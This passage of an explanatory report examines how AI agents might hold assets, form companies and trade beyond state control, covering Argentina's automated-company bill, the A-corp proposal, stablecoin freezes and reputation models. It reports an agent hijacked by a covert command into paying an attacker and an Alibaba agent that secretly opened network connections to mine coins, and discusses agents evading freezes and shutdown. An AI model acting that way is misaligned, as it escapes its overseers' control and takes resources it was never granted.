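President Javier Milei's government sent a bill to the Argentine Congress at the end of May 2026, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). The bill would change the general law on companies. It defines an "automated company" as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation, according to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*. Such a company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name. The bill also includes a company form for DAOs.

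Milei described a more radical "non-human corporation" in the *Financial Times*. It would have legal personality and limited liability, with or without human shareholders, according to A24's *En una columna del Financial Times, Javier Milei defendió el desarrollo*. The bill's definition alone does not produce a company without people, because a company without employees can still have owners whom a court can find. If a company could also have no shareholders, Argentina would offer by statute what Bayern tried to build from an operating agreement.

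Article 14 of the bill would make these companies liable, with their own assets, for harm they cause. Letra P's *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros* objects that the provision does not settle who controls those assets or who answers for a crime. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that such companies could give AI systems a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The bill was still in committee at the end of September 2026, so Milei's description of it is not a description of existing Argentine law.

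### The A-corp

The "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is an academic proposal that starts from the question of how a court could tell which AI system did something when agents copy themselves, merge and disappear. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identity, which links an agent's action to the human behind it, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent, with stable goals, that a penalty could influence.

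An A-corp would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Identifiable humans would own it, and AI systems would run it. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, which would work rather like an unforgeable company seal. A contract or payment would bind the A-corp only if it carried the certificate, and the manager could pass on narrower permissions to other agents. If an agent used the certificate to rent a server and then attacked a hospital from that server, investigators could trace the rental to the A-corp and then to its owners.

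The solution to thick identity is more speculative. An AI system needs money, energy and above all compute to achieve any goal, and the A-corp would own these resources. A manager that gave the certificate to an agent with different goals could lose them. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect managers to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and expect badly run A-corps to run out of resources. The surviving A-corps would each behave like a single agent that takes care not to lose money in court.

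Companies with human managers also have to guard against employees with other goals, and many survive for years despite theft and mismanagement, so the selection might be slow. The argument also requires the agents to keep most of their resources inside the A-corp, since an agent with cryptocurrency elsewhere would have less to fear from a judgment. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough and discuss legal mandates, but these would be hardest to enforce against agents that nobody can find.

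### Laws against personhood

Some American states, by contrast, have laws in force against legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah's 2024 statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is broader. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood and bar them from owning property, including financial accounts and intellectual property. It would also bar them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Legislators in Missouri have proposed similar rules, and Oklahoma's House Bill 3546 would deny AI systems personhood. These bills show the direction of opinion in several legislatures, but they have no legal effect unless enacted.

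A ban on AI personhood does not necessarily stop an AI system from using a company. If an LLC follows a program's decisions, the legal person is the LLC, and Idaho's statute does not take away the LLC's rights. Ohio's bill would address this more directly by excluding AI systems from management, but a human director could still sign whatever the system proposed.

American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal management. If Delaware allowed AI managers and Ohio banned them, an Ohio court would have to decide whether the ban overrode this rule.

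### How a shell changes a state's hold

The existing and proposed forms differ mainly in whether a person or firm has to stay behind the company.

| Form | Owner | Role of the AI system | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memberless LLC | nobody | the operating agreement makes its decisions binding | untested reading of state law |
| Wyoming DAO company | members | programs can share in management | available since 2021 |
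| Delaware AIC | one member | manager | draft |
| Argentine automated company | shareholders, whom Milei would make optional | does the ordinary work | bill, in committee in September |
| A-corp | identifiable humans | manager, with a digital certificate | academic proposal |

Suppose a registered company owns the AI's workshop and the workshop poisons a neighbour's well. The neighbour can look up the company, deliver the claim to its registered agent and ask the court to sell the building. This gives the neighbour much more recourse than they would have against an AI that holds only cryptocurrency. The improvement over an ordinary front is smaller, because the neighbour could also have sued the front and taken the building.

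Defenders of the Delaware proposal rely on this effect. In Fortune (2026), Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, who founded the legal-technology company Norm AI, argue that a legal form makes an AI system "legible to law" and creates a target for damages. That is true of the company's assets, but the program that ran a dissolved company could start again, as phoenix companies do.

A shell also gives the agent something to lose if the agent keeps assets in it. If the agent has a $100,000 workshop in the company and $900,000 in cryptocurrency elsewhere, dissolution threatens a tenth of its wealth. A minimum capital requirement prevents the company from being empty. But in Delaware the capital would come from the member, so the member would bear much of the loss, and the threat might influence the agent only through its operator.

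Competition between jurisdictions could weaken these ties. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in fees and taxes from companies, about a third of its revenue according to Fasken, and Texas and Nevada have been attracting companies away from it. Patibanda-Sanchez has acknowledged that revenue from AICs partly motivates the proposal. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that the investor Mark Cuban has urged governors to let anyone incorporate with an AI agent and stablecoins (crypto tokens pegged to a currency), arguing that the "first to market makes a killing". Milei promises a low tax rate and, according to El Destape's *Milei impulsa un plan de empresas “sin humanos”*, wants to let shareholders choose their company's governance law.

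Supporters of the Delaware plan argue that AI businesses will move offshore if American states offer no suitable legal form. Some might, but an agent that wanted to avoid supervision would have little reason to choose Delaware's version, which requires capital and records and allows immediate closure, when it could use an ordinary LLC without these conditions. The trial would mostly attract firms that some state can already regulate. A company that registers abroad also remains subject to the laws of the states where it trades, as does a multinational that moves its profits.

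Secrecy about owners is a more immediate weakness, because it affects companies that anyone can form today. To test the market for anonymous companies for *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. The experiment is old, and an email enquiry is not a completed registration, but an AI agent could send such emails as easily as a person.

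The United States passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the country, so the requirement covered only foreign companies that register to do business there. Delaware's draft would put the name of an AIC's member on the public record, but that member could be an ordinary Delaware LLC, whose owners the state does not publish. The sandbox committee could ask for the owners' names, but the draft would keep its files closed to the public. A customer harmed by an AIC might therefore find the company and its member in the register without learning which person had profited.

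## Cryptocurrency as a substitute for bank accounts and ownership

A bank checks a customer's identity before opening an account, but a program can create a cryptocurrency wallet without such a check. An AI agent can therefore hold money without a company or a person acting as its front. This is the main practical reason to think agents could do without a state's institutions.

### Keys and wallets

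A blockchain is a ledger of payments, and many computers keep identical copies of it. A wallet starts with a private key, a very large random number that a program can generate in a fraction of a second. A mathematical procedure turns the key into a public address, and nobody can feasibly work back from the address to the key. To spend coins, the holder signs a payment order with the private key. The network's computers check that the signature matches the address and that the address has enough coins, then add the payment to the ledger.

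None of these steps involves a name. Whoever has the key can spend the coins, whether the person who earned them, a thief or a program. American rules allow for this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2013 the Treasury's financial-crime unit classified exchanges, but not ordinary holders of virtual currency, as money transmitters.

A wallet gives its holder control of the coins, which is different from legal ownership. An agent with $100,000 in coins doesn't need to pay a front to guard them, as it would for a workshop of the same value. But it still needs a front to buy a workshop with them, and it can't sue someone who copies the wallet's key and takes the coins.

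Mistakes are also hard to undo. A bank can often reverse a mistaken payment, but a blockchain has no central operator to ask. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 after the attacker covertly gave it a command.

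If an AI system copies itself along with the key to its wallet, each copy can spend the whole balance. Developers can require several keys to sign each payment, and Marino and Juels suggest giving one of them to a human as a safeguard. An agent with such a wallet would again depend on a person.

### One payment from wallet to seller

Suppose an agent buys $2,000 worth of machine parts from a German supplier. It pays in USDT, the largest stablecoin, which the company Tether issues and keeps close to one dollar.

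1. The agent's program signs the payment. The program and its key are on a server, and the company that hosts the server can switch it off. Unless special hardware protects the key, the host may also be able to copy it.
2. The order goes to the USDT smart contract, which records how many tokens each address has. If Tether has put the agent's address on its blacklist, the payment fails. Only Tether can trigger such a freeze in the contract, according to BlockSec (2026), a company that sells tools for complying with crypto rules.
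3. Computers in many countries add the payment to the ledger. A single company or state would normally find it very hard to stop them.
4. The supplier now has 2,000 USDT but owes its wages and taxes in euros. It sends the tokens to an exchange that serves as its off-ramp, a service that turns cryptocurrency into ordinary money or goods. The exchange knows the supplier's identity and can hold back tokens from a suspicious address.
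5. The supplier ships the parts. It needs a delivery address, and a court could order it not to deliver.

A state can therefore intervene through the host, the issuer, the exchange or the seller. If the agent pays in bitcoin, there is no issuer. The exchange matters less if the seller can pay its own suppliers in USDT, and a seller of data or server time needs no delivery address. The agent still needs a host in all of these cases.

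When a firm pays through a bank, the bank knows who is paying. In the example, nobody handling the payment needs to know that the payer is an AI agent. But Tether can freeze an address without knowing who controls it, so a state can sometimes have the money frozen without finding the agent.

### Whether a wallet makes an agent independent

Marino and Juels make the strongest case that it could. They argue that cryptocurrency and smart contracts create three kinds of harm that do not arise when an agent uses ordinary money:

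- Autonomy: nobody may be able to stop or reverse what the agent does with its coins.
- Anonymity: investigators may be unable to connect the payments to the agent, or even to tell that an agent made them.
- Automaticity: a smart contract can pay suppliers and helpers automatically, so they don't have to trust the agent.

In an example from Marino and Juels, someone tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The police may not be able to delete the contract or trace the agent, and the contract can keep taking money from victims even after the agent stops running. An agent might also start acquiring cryptocurrency on its own. Marino and Juels report that researchers at Alibaba found that one of their agents had opened hidden network connections to mine coins, though nobody had told it to.

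They accept that exchanges and stablecoin issuers can exert control, but expect that an agent could learn to use services with weak checks. They argue mostly from how the technology works and use a few incidents as illustrations. They also list objections to their own argument: people often reveal their identity when they exchange coins for money, the ledger is public, and the Ethereum network has reversed transactions at least once. A harmful smart contract also needs less independence than an agent trying to survive, because the contract can do damage after its maker has gone.

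Allen and colleagues call the idea that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an agent autonomous an industry misconception. In their terms, an agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on its own perception and learning, and "execution autonomy" if others cannot easily tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither. It lets the agent pay without asking a human each time, which they call automation, and conventional payment systems can do the same. Whoever runs the agent's server can still turn the agent off.

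Ari Juels co-wrote the first paper and co-edited the second, so the two do not come from opposing camps. Marino and Juels are mainly concerned with stopping an agent's payments, while Allen and colleagues are mainly concerned with stopping the agent itself. Both can be right about the same agent, since its operator might switch it off in a minute and still be unable to recover what it had spent.

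The reply works best for an agent with an operator. Without one, the hosting company may not know that there is anything to switch off. Some developers run agents on networks of protected hardware, which hide the program from the machine's owner. The survey warns that combining agents with decentralised systems could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents". A wallet would give such an agent money, but it would also need a supply of compute.

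Industry partners helped fund the survey, and Juels is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a crypto company. If these interests had influenced the survey, it would probably exaggerate what wallets can do, but it plays down their capabilities.

### What the crime figures measure

Criminals and sanctioned organisations are the closest large-scale comparison for an agent without legal standing, because many of them cannot safely use a bank in their own name. Chainalysis, which sells blockchain-tracing services to governments and crypto companies, estimates that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, 162% more than in 2024 (Kim, 2026, *Illicit Crypto Hits All-Time High $154B; Stablecoins Lead at 84%*). Stablecoins made up 84% of that volume, and the illicit share of all crypto transactions was below 1% (Garcia, 2026, *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto*).

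Chainalysis explained its method in the previous year's edition, *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). Its analysts link addresses to criminal groups and sanctioned entities, then add up what those addresses received. The totals rise as the analysts identify more addresses. Chainalysis raised its figure for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion a year later, and its figure for 2024 from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion. Torpey uses the $57.2 billion figure for comparison in *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*.

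An ordinary drug dealer who takes payment in cryptocurrency looks like any other merchant on the ledger, so Chainalysis generally counts such payments as illicit only if it has outside confirmation. It also left out Monero, a coin designed to hide who pays whom. The percentage covers only transactions in which Chainalysis can identify at least one party. An AI agent that earned coins and paid its bills would not appear in the illicit total unless somebody connected its address to a crime.

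A rival company, TRM Labs, estimated $158 billion, or 1.2% of the volume it could attribute. Its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) counts thefts and payments to addresses that TRM's analysts have linked to illicit groups, but leaves out the later laundering of the proceeds. TRM also sells tracing tools. Both companies benefit if customers think crypto crime is a large problem, although both also serve crypto businesses that want it to look small.

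The Chainalysis and TRM totals agree less than they seem to. Much of the money moved in A7A5, a rouble stablecoin that analysts treat as illicit because of sanctions. Chainalysis put A7A5 transactions at $93 billion and TRM put them at $72 billion. If each company included its full A7A5 figure in its total, the remainder is about $61 billion for Chainalysis and $86 billion for TRM. On the same assumption, other stablecoins account for about $36 billion of Chainalysis's remainder, or 59%, which is close to the 63% share that stablecoins had in its 2024 figures. Chainalysis's headline stablecoin share of 84% is therefore probably due more to A7A5 than to a general preference among criminals.

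### How often Tether freezes tokens

On 23 April 2026, Tether (2026) announced that it had frozen $344 million at two addresses after American authorities shared information about them. It said it had frozen more than $4.4 billion in total in its work with law enforcement, and that it was working with more than 340 agencies in 65 countries. Tether has good reason to publicise such numbers because regulators have long criticised it, but every freeze appears on the ledger, so outsiders can check much of this.

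The most complete count is *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), by the blockchain-data company Bitquery. It covers every USDT freeze on the two main blockchains, Ethereum and Tron, from 2017 to 12 August 2026. Tether had frozen 11,045 addresses, which held $5.85 billion at the time. They included all 180 Ethereum and Tron addresses on the US Treasury's sanctions list, so Tether evidently acts when a state names an address.

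BlockSec writes that Tether can freeze tokens on a verified request from a law-enforcement agency, without a court order or any warning to the holder. Tether can later destroy the tokens and issue new ones to the authorities, which typically does require a court order.

BlockSec also counted 4,163 addresses that Tether froze in 2025, with $1.26 billion in them. Tether released only 150 of these, or 3.6%, before the end of the year. This figure excludes later releases, and an address frozen in December had only a few weeks to be released. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* (2026) mistakenly describes it as the share of blacklisted addresses that Tether has ever released. In Bitquery's longer record, Tether had released 1,303 addresses, or 11.8%. The median wait was 49 days on Tron and 386 days on Ethereum.

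Only four of the released addresses had ever carried a label linking them to illicit activity. Bitquery concludes that Tether had frozen the others by mistake, although a missing label is weak evidence of innocence. A firm whose funds are frozen by mistake can send Tether its contracts and hire a lawyer. An AI agent would have to explain who it was or find a front to claim the money, and the front would have to give a name to Tether, which works closely with the police. A mistaken freeze would therefore hurt an innocent agent more than it would an innocent firm.

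Freezes often come too late. Bitquery compared the time between an address's first receipt and its freeze with the share of money that had already left:

| Time until the freeze | Already gone on Ethereum | Already gone on Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41% | 72% |
| 8 to 30 days | 72% | 82% |
| 31 to 180 days | 72% | 95% |
| More than 180 days | 88% | 99% |

Four in five freezes came after more than a week. The table shows that freezes work better on savings than on money that moves quickly. BlockSec likewise found that a third of the addresses frozen in 2025 were already empty. Some of the missing money in the table was ordinary spending, so it doesn't show how many holders moved money to avoid a freeze.

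Stablecoin issuers also differ in how many addresses they freeze. Circle, which issues USDC, had frozen 808 addresses on Ethereum, compared with about 3,000 for Tether. Critics have accused Circle of acting too slowly, according to DL News' *Tether helps US feds by freezing $344m in USDT tied to crime*.

### Stablecoins, bitcoin and privacy coins

An agent with regular bills needs money that keeps its value and that sellers accept. Dollar stablecoins meet these needs best because the company that issues them holds reserves and promises to exchange each token for a dollar. But a state can order that company to freeze the tokens that would be most useful to an agent.

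| | Freezing | Price | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar stablecoins | the issuer can freeze them in any wallet | close to one dollar | the usual choice for crypto payments |
| Bitcoin | nobody can freeze it in a private wallet, but an exchange can freeze deposits | fluctuates widely | easy to sell, but few sellers set prices in it |
| Privacy coins such as Monero | as with bitcoin, and payments are harder to trace | fluctuates widely | fewer exchanges, some use on illegal markets |

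New payment systems for AI agents reinforce this pattern. Marino and Juels mention x402, a standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, and a protocol from Google and several payment companies that also supports stablecoins. But Allen and colleagues observe that cryptocurrency has not become widely used for payments, so the choice of sellers is still limited.

Illicit users have moved in the same direction. Kim reports that bitcoin's share of illicit volume fell from about 70% in 2020 to about 7% in 2025. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* says that sellers on illegal online markets and gangs that extort ransoms from hacked companies still mostly used bitcoin in 2024. Many criminals evidently accept the risk of having their stablecoins frozen, although the same report notes that freezes can make stablecoins a poor tool for them. The $1.26 billion that Tether froze in 2025 equals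 about 3.5% of the roughly $36 billion that illicit addresses received in stablecoins other than A7A5, and a loss of a few per cent would be tolerable for most illegal businesses. The comparison is rough because some of the frozen money had arrived in earlier years and some of the $36 billion was in other companies' tokens.

The risk affects saving more than paying. Suppose an agent has $120,000 and needs $10,000 a month for server time. If it keeps everything in one USDT wallet, a single freeze locks all of it. If it keeps everything in bitcoin and the price falls by 40%, the money lasts about seven months instead of twelve. If it holds bitcoin and converts only the coming month's money into USDT, a freeze locks at most $10,000, but its bitcoin can still lose value. A firm with a bank account can avoid both risks, and if a state freezes the account, the firm can usually challenge the freeze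 in court.

### Rules for issuers, exchanges and anonymous accounts

The United States passed its first federal law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It treats issuers as financial institutions, so they must have anti-money-laundering programmes and comply with sanctions. They must also have the technical ability to carry out lawful orders to freeze, seize or destroy tokens. According to BlockSec's summary, foreign issuers such as Tether must show that they can comply with such orders, and issuers have until mid-2028 to meet all the requirements. Tether has frozen sanctioned addresses under its own policy since December 2023, and the law makes this kind of cooperation a condition of serving the American market.

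The duty to comply with an order falls on the token issuer. An AI agent can keep tokens in its own wallet until someone identifies the address and an order names it. A Senate Banking Committee document describes another gap, which could let people outside the United States pay sanctioned actors in stablecoins beyond the reach of American enforcement.

From 10 July 2027, European Union Regulation 2024/1624 will ban banks and crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts, including accounts that use privacy coins to hide transactions. The ban does not cover makers of wallet software who have no control over their users' coins. An AI agent could therefore still generate a key and hold bitcoin in Europe, but it could not lawfully have an anonymous account at an exchange, and it would need a person or company to act as its front to pass the identity check.

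The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, published a report on stablecoins in March 2026. Transparency International U.S. (2026) notes that the report highlights misuse through unhosted wallets, whose users hold their own keys, and through direct transfers between users. No exchange takes part in such a transfer, so no company checks who the parties are. BlockSec interprets the report as shifting supervision towards what happens to tokens after the issuer sells them.

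The FATF cannot make law, but it evaluates countries and puts those with weak controls on a "grey list". Foreign banks then examine customers from those countries more closely, which gives governments a strong reason to comply, as BlockSec explains in a handbook on crypto payments. This pressure matters because an agent can use an exchange in whichever country has the weakest controls.

Some evidence suggests that stricter rules at exchanges push sanctioned users elsewhere without stopping them. TRM found that flows between sanctioned entities and centralised exchanges fell by nearly 30% from 2024 to 2025, while flows through decentralised services and services with few or no identity checks rose by more than 200%. These percentages do not show whether the increase offset the decrease in dollars. Such rules would probably make cashing out more expensive for an AI agent, which would have to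 pay fees at riskier services or pay a person to act as its front.

### Evasion with and without a state's support

States were behind the largest recent cases. Sanctioned entities moved $104 billion of the $154 billion in Chainalysis's total, according to Blockhead's *Sanctions Evasion Through Crypto Surged Sevenfold in 2025, Chainalysis Report Shows* (2026). Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, said that states, above all Russia, had begun to take part "in earnest", according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Crime Hits Record Levels as Nation-States Dodge Sanctions*.

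Russia passed a law in 2024 that allowed cryptocurrency in international payments, and the token A7A5 followed in February 2025. TRM describes A7A5 and the related payment network A7 as part of a state-backed strategy to rely less on the dollar. It also cautions that not all of A7A5's volume is sanctions evasion, because some of it is trade that aligns with Russian policy. The European Union has banned all transactions in the token.

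A7A5 is a stablecoin too, but its users have much less reason to fear an American freezing order. An AI agent could perhaps hold such a token, but it would then depend on Russian rather than American goodwill, and few sellers of server time in Europe or the United States would accept the token.

North Korea's thefts are more relevant to whether an issuer can stop a determined thief. North Korean hackers took about 59% of the more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures cited in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025). They took nearly $1.5 billion in a single theft from the exchange Bybit in February. In March, a joint unit of Tether, TRM and the Tron blockchain froze $9 million connected to that theft, about 0.6% of the amount stolen. Others may have recovered more, but the hackers clearly kept most of the money away from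 this unit. Like the North Korean IT workers, they had a government behind them.

TRM estimates that Chinese-language escrow services and underground banks, which it does not consider state-directed, handled more than $103 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from about $123 million in 2020. These private businesses have staff and customers, and they use brokers, casinos and people who lend their bank accounts to turn tokens into ordinary money. Their size is evidence that large-scale evasion does not require a state's active support, but it does not show how much they depend on officials who tolerate them.

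Ransomware gangs could hold their money without a state's permission but had trouble spending it. Their income fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. About 39% of the funds that Chainalysis followed in 2024 went to centralised exchanges, where an investigator can ask for the customer's name. Large sums stayed in private wallets, which Chainalysis attributes to fear of being caught while cashing out.

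An agent might have less need to cash out than these gangs. It doesn't buy houses or cars, and its largest expense would probably be server time. If a hosting company accepted USDT, the agent could pay it directly without opening an account at an exchange. The hosting company would convert the tokens to dollars in its own name, and the police could ask the company which server the payment was for.

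## Agreements without courts: reputation, escrow and smart contracts

When an agent buys $2,000 worth of machine parts with a stablecoin, either the agent pays first or the supplier ships first. Whoever goes first risks losing the money or the parts. A firm that was cheated could sue, but an agent without legal standing could not. How much this matters depends on how often people keep their promises because they fear a lawsuit. That fear seems to play a small part in much ordinary business.

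### Lawful trade that rarely reaches a court

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin, and six law firms. One packaging maker had checked samples of its orders from four different years. Depending on the year, between 59.5% and 75% had no agreed terms or no binding contract, even though the firm could not salvage packaging printed with a customer's design. Sales staff routinely let customers cancel legally binding orders. A law firm with more than 40 lawyers and a large commercial practice handled only about six contract trials a year.

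Companies kept their word mainly because they wanted further orders. Purchasing agents also gossiped about bad suppliers, credit agencies reported late payers, and some buyers sent their suppliers report cards. But Macaulay observed that legal rights can influence a negotiation even if nobody mentions them, and that companies wanted enforceable contracts when the work was long and complex or a default could do great damage. More than 100 lawyers produced a 400-page contract for the sale of the Empire State Building. Macaulay's sample was small and, as he acknowledged, possibly biased.

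Diamond dealers replaced the courts with their own system, an example of what scholars call private ordering. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which had 2,000 members. They could make a binding deal with a handshake and the words "mazel and broche", and sellers often gave buyers 30 or 60 days to pay. Members had to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators, who received about 150 disputes a year and kept a judgment secret if the loser paid promptly. If he did not pay within ten working days, the club posted his photograph on its premises and informed diamond exchanges around the world, and it could also expel him. The arbitrators sometimes turned to rabbinical courts, which could ban an Orthodox dealer from the Jewish community.

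State courts supported this system by refusing to hear disputes that members had agreed to arbitrate. They could also confirm an arbitrator's award, which gave it the force of a court judgment, though winners rarely needed to ask for this. An AI agent might join a similar club under a cryptographic key and have as much to lose from expulsion as a dealer does, but it could not ask a court to confirm an award.

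The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, are a more disputed example. They relied on overseas agents who could have kept their goods. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) argued that the traders formed a coalition based on reputation at a time when courts could do little to enforce contracts. Members shared news about agents and would not hire one who had cheated any of them. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, Greif (1993) supported this with a game-theoretical model in which each merchant had a selfish reason to join the boycott, because a known cheat had few other job prospects to protect and would have needed a higher wage to stay honest.

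Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They find no example that shows the coalition existed, and write that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. A web of trusted associates also helped some traders. Greif defended his account in a 2008 reply, *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. Because the facts are disputed, the Maghribi traders are weak evidence that long-distance trade can do without courts, although the mechanism Greif described could still work elsewhere.

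Merchants who seldom trade with the same partner twice need another way to learn about past cheating. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled one in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), with the medieval fairs of Champagne in mind. Before a deal, each merchant pays a private judge to say whether the other has any unpaid judgments. A merchant who is then cheated can complain to the judge, who awards damages and records whether the cheat pays. The judge cannot seize anything, but merchants avoid anyone with an unpaid judgment. The model shows that such a system could work without a state's force, but not whether the fairs actually worked this way. A shared database could do the judge's job cheaply for AI agents if it could tell them apart.

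### When keeping a promise pays

In all of these systems, traders are honest because they would otherwise lose future trade. A standard model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, gives the condition under which this works. Two traders deal once per round, and each can keep the bargain or cheat. If both keep it, each gets R. If both cheat, each gets P, which is less than R. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets T, which is more than R. Suppose each trader keeps the bargain until the other cheats, then cheats in every round after that.

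With the discount factor δ from the calculation of a front's wages, an honest trader can expect R in every round, worth R/(1−δ) in total. A cheat gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1−δ). Honesty is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. A trader therefore has to value the next round at least half as much as the current one.

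But the partner may be gone or unrecognisable in the next round. If the partner is still there and recognisable with probability s, the effective discount factor is only δs. At δ = 0.95, s must be at least 0.526, so cooperation survives up to a 47% chance of losing the partner each round. Even agents that developers often shut down might stay within this limit, but it shrinks quickly as the gain from cheating grows. In the table, R is 3 and P is 1 throughout.

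| Gain from cheating (T) | Lowest δ | Highest chance of disappearance at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 21% |
| 21 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 41 | 0.95 | none |

The condition also assumes that the victim notices the cheating before the next round. If noticing takes k rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them, and δ^k must meet the threshold. With δ = 0.95, honesty is still the better strategy at T = 5 if the victim takes 13 rounds to notice, but at T = 21 it no longer is if the victim takes three. A partner can therefore rely on reputation more safely when the work is easy to check.

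### What newcomers pay when names are cheap

An agent can take a new name by creating a new key, so it may disappear by choice rather than by accident. If others trusted newcomers, it could cheat, change its name and cheat again, earning T in every round, and no value of δ would make it honest.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem for people on the internet. In its model, each player meets a random partner in each round and sees what that partner has done under their current name. Players can take a new name for free. In each round a fraction α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them, so 1−α works like a discount factor.

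A good way to deter people from cheating and returning under a new name is to let established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it until they are established themselves. A cheat who returns under a new name has to go through this again, which removes the profit from cheating. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers suffer because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

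If mistakes are rare, the dues reduce the average payoff by a fraction α/(2−α) of what full cooperation would give. Players who stay for ten rounds on average lose about 5%, while those who stay for four lose about 14%. Short-lived agents would therefore lose more to earn the same trust. Real newcomers have also faced worse terms. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. When strangers traded cards for the game *Magic* online, the one without a reputation had to send first.

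The same reasoning limits how much a trader can be trusted with. A trader has no reason to stay honest if cheating brings in more than it costs to start again under another name. If an agent can rebuild its reputation for $500, a supplier who gives it $5,000 worth of goods on credit needs some other protection.

Friedman and Resnick consider other ways to give traders a reason to keep their names. An entry fee would work, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats might exclude poor, honest traders. Traders could instead post a deposit that they lose if they cheat, but this requires an authority to decide who cheated. Their preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary verifies each applicant's identity and certifies a single pseudonym for that person without seeing which pseudonym it is.

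An intermediary can limit people to one identifier each because each person has one true identity to check. A program that runs as 1,000 copies could ask for 1,000 identifiers. The intermediary could tie each identifier to a human or a company, but an AI agent would then need an operator or a front. A lasting name also makes an agent easier for a state to reach. If the agent keeps one payment address for years to reassure its customers, investigators have a long record of its dealings and a stablecoin issuer can freeze the address.

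### Copies as traders and as partners

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem of recognising agents with a story set in 2030. A household's AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, and the copies bring in agents based on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI reports that the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. A trader cheated by such a group would not know whom to avoid.

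Copies that sign all their deals with the same key share a reputation, which one dishonest copy can ruin for the rest. This gives them a reason to watch one another, but it also lets them cheat many customers at once. Suppose a name handles ten deals a day at the payoffs T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, with δ = 0.95 per day. Losing the name means losing two points per deal on every later day, which has a present value of 380 points. Cheating gains two points per deal. If the copies can take on more than 190 customers in one day, they gain more by cheating them all and abandoning the name. A firm would usually need more staff or stock to take so many orders in a day, whereas an agent might only need more compute.

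Copies of one model may also trust one another more than firms do. If two copies pursue exactly the same outcome, neither gains from cheating the other, so they need no contract or court. Even departments of one company rarely agree this closely, since their managers compete for budgets and promotions. A group of such copies could divide a large project and transfer money among themselves without written terms.

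But two copies do not necessarily have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues write that an AI system's objectives depend on its instructions and accumulated memories as well as its training, and that a cluster of agents may share goals, compete or do some of each. A copy negotiating for a buyer has a reason to mislead a copy negotiating for the seller. An impostor could also pretend to be a copy, or steal a key. Even perfect trust among copies would only replace agreements within the group, and the copies would still need agreements with the companies that host them and the people who own workshops.

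### Whether reputation needs law behind it

In episode 44 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI risk, host Daniel Filan asked Peter Salib, one of the lawyers who proposed the A-corp, why reputation would not be enough for small, repeated trades with AI systems. Filan pointed out that going to court often costs more than the purchase in dispute, and that customers can punish a dishonest company by complaining in public.

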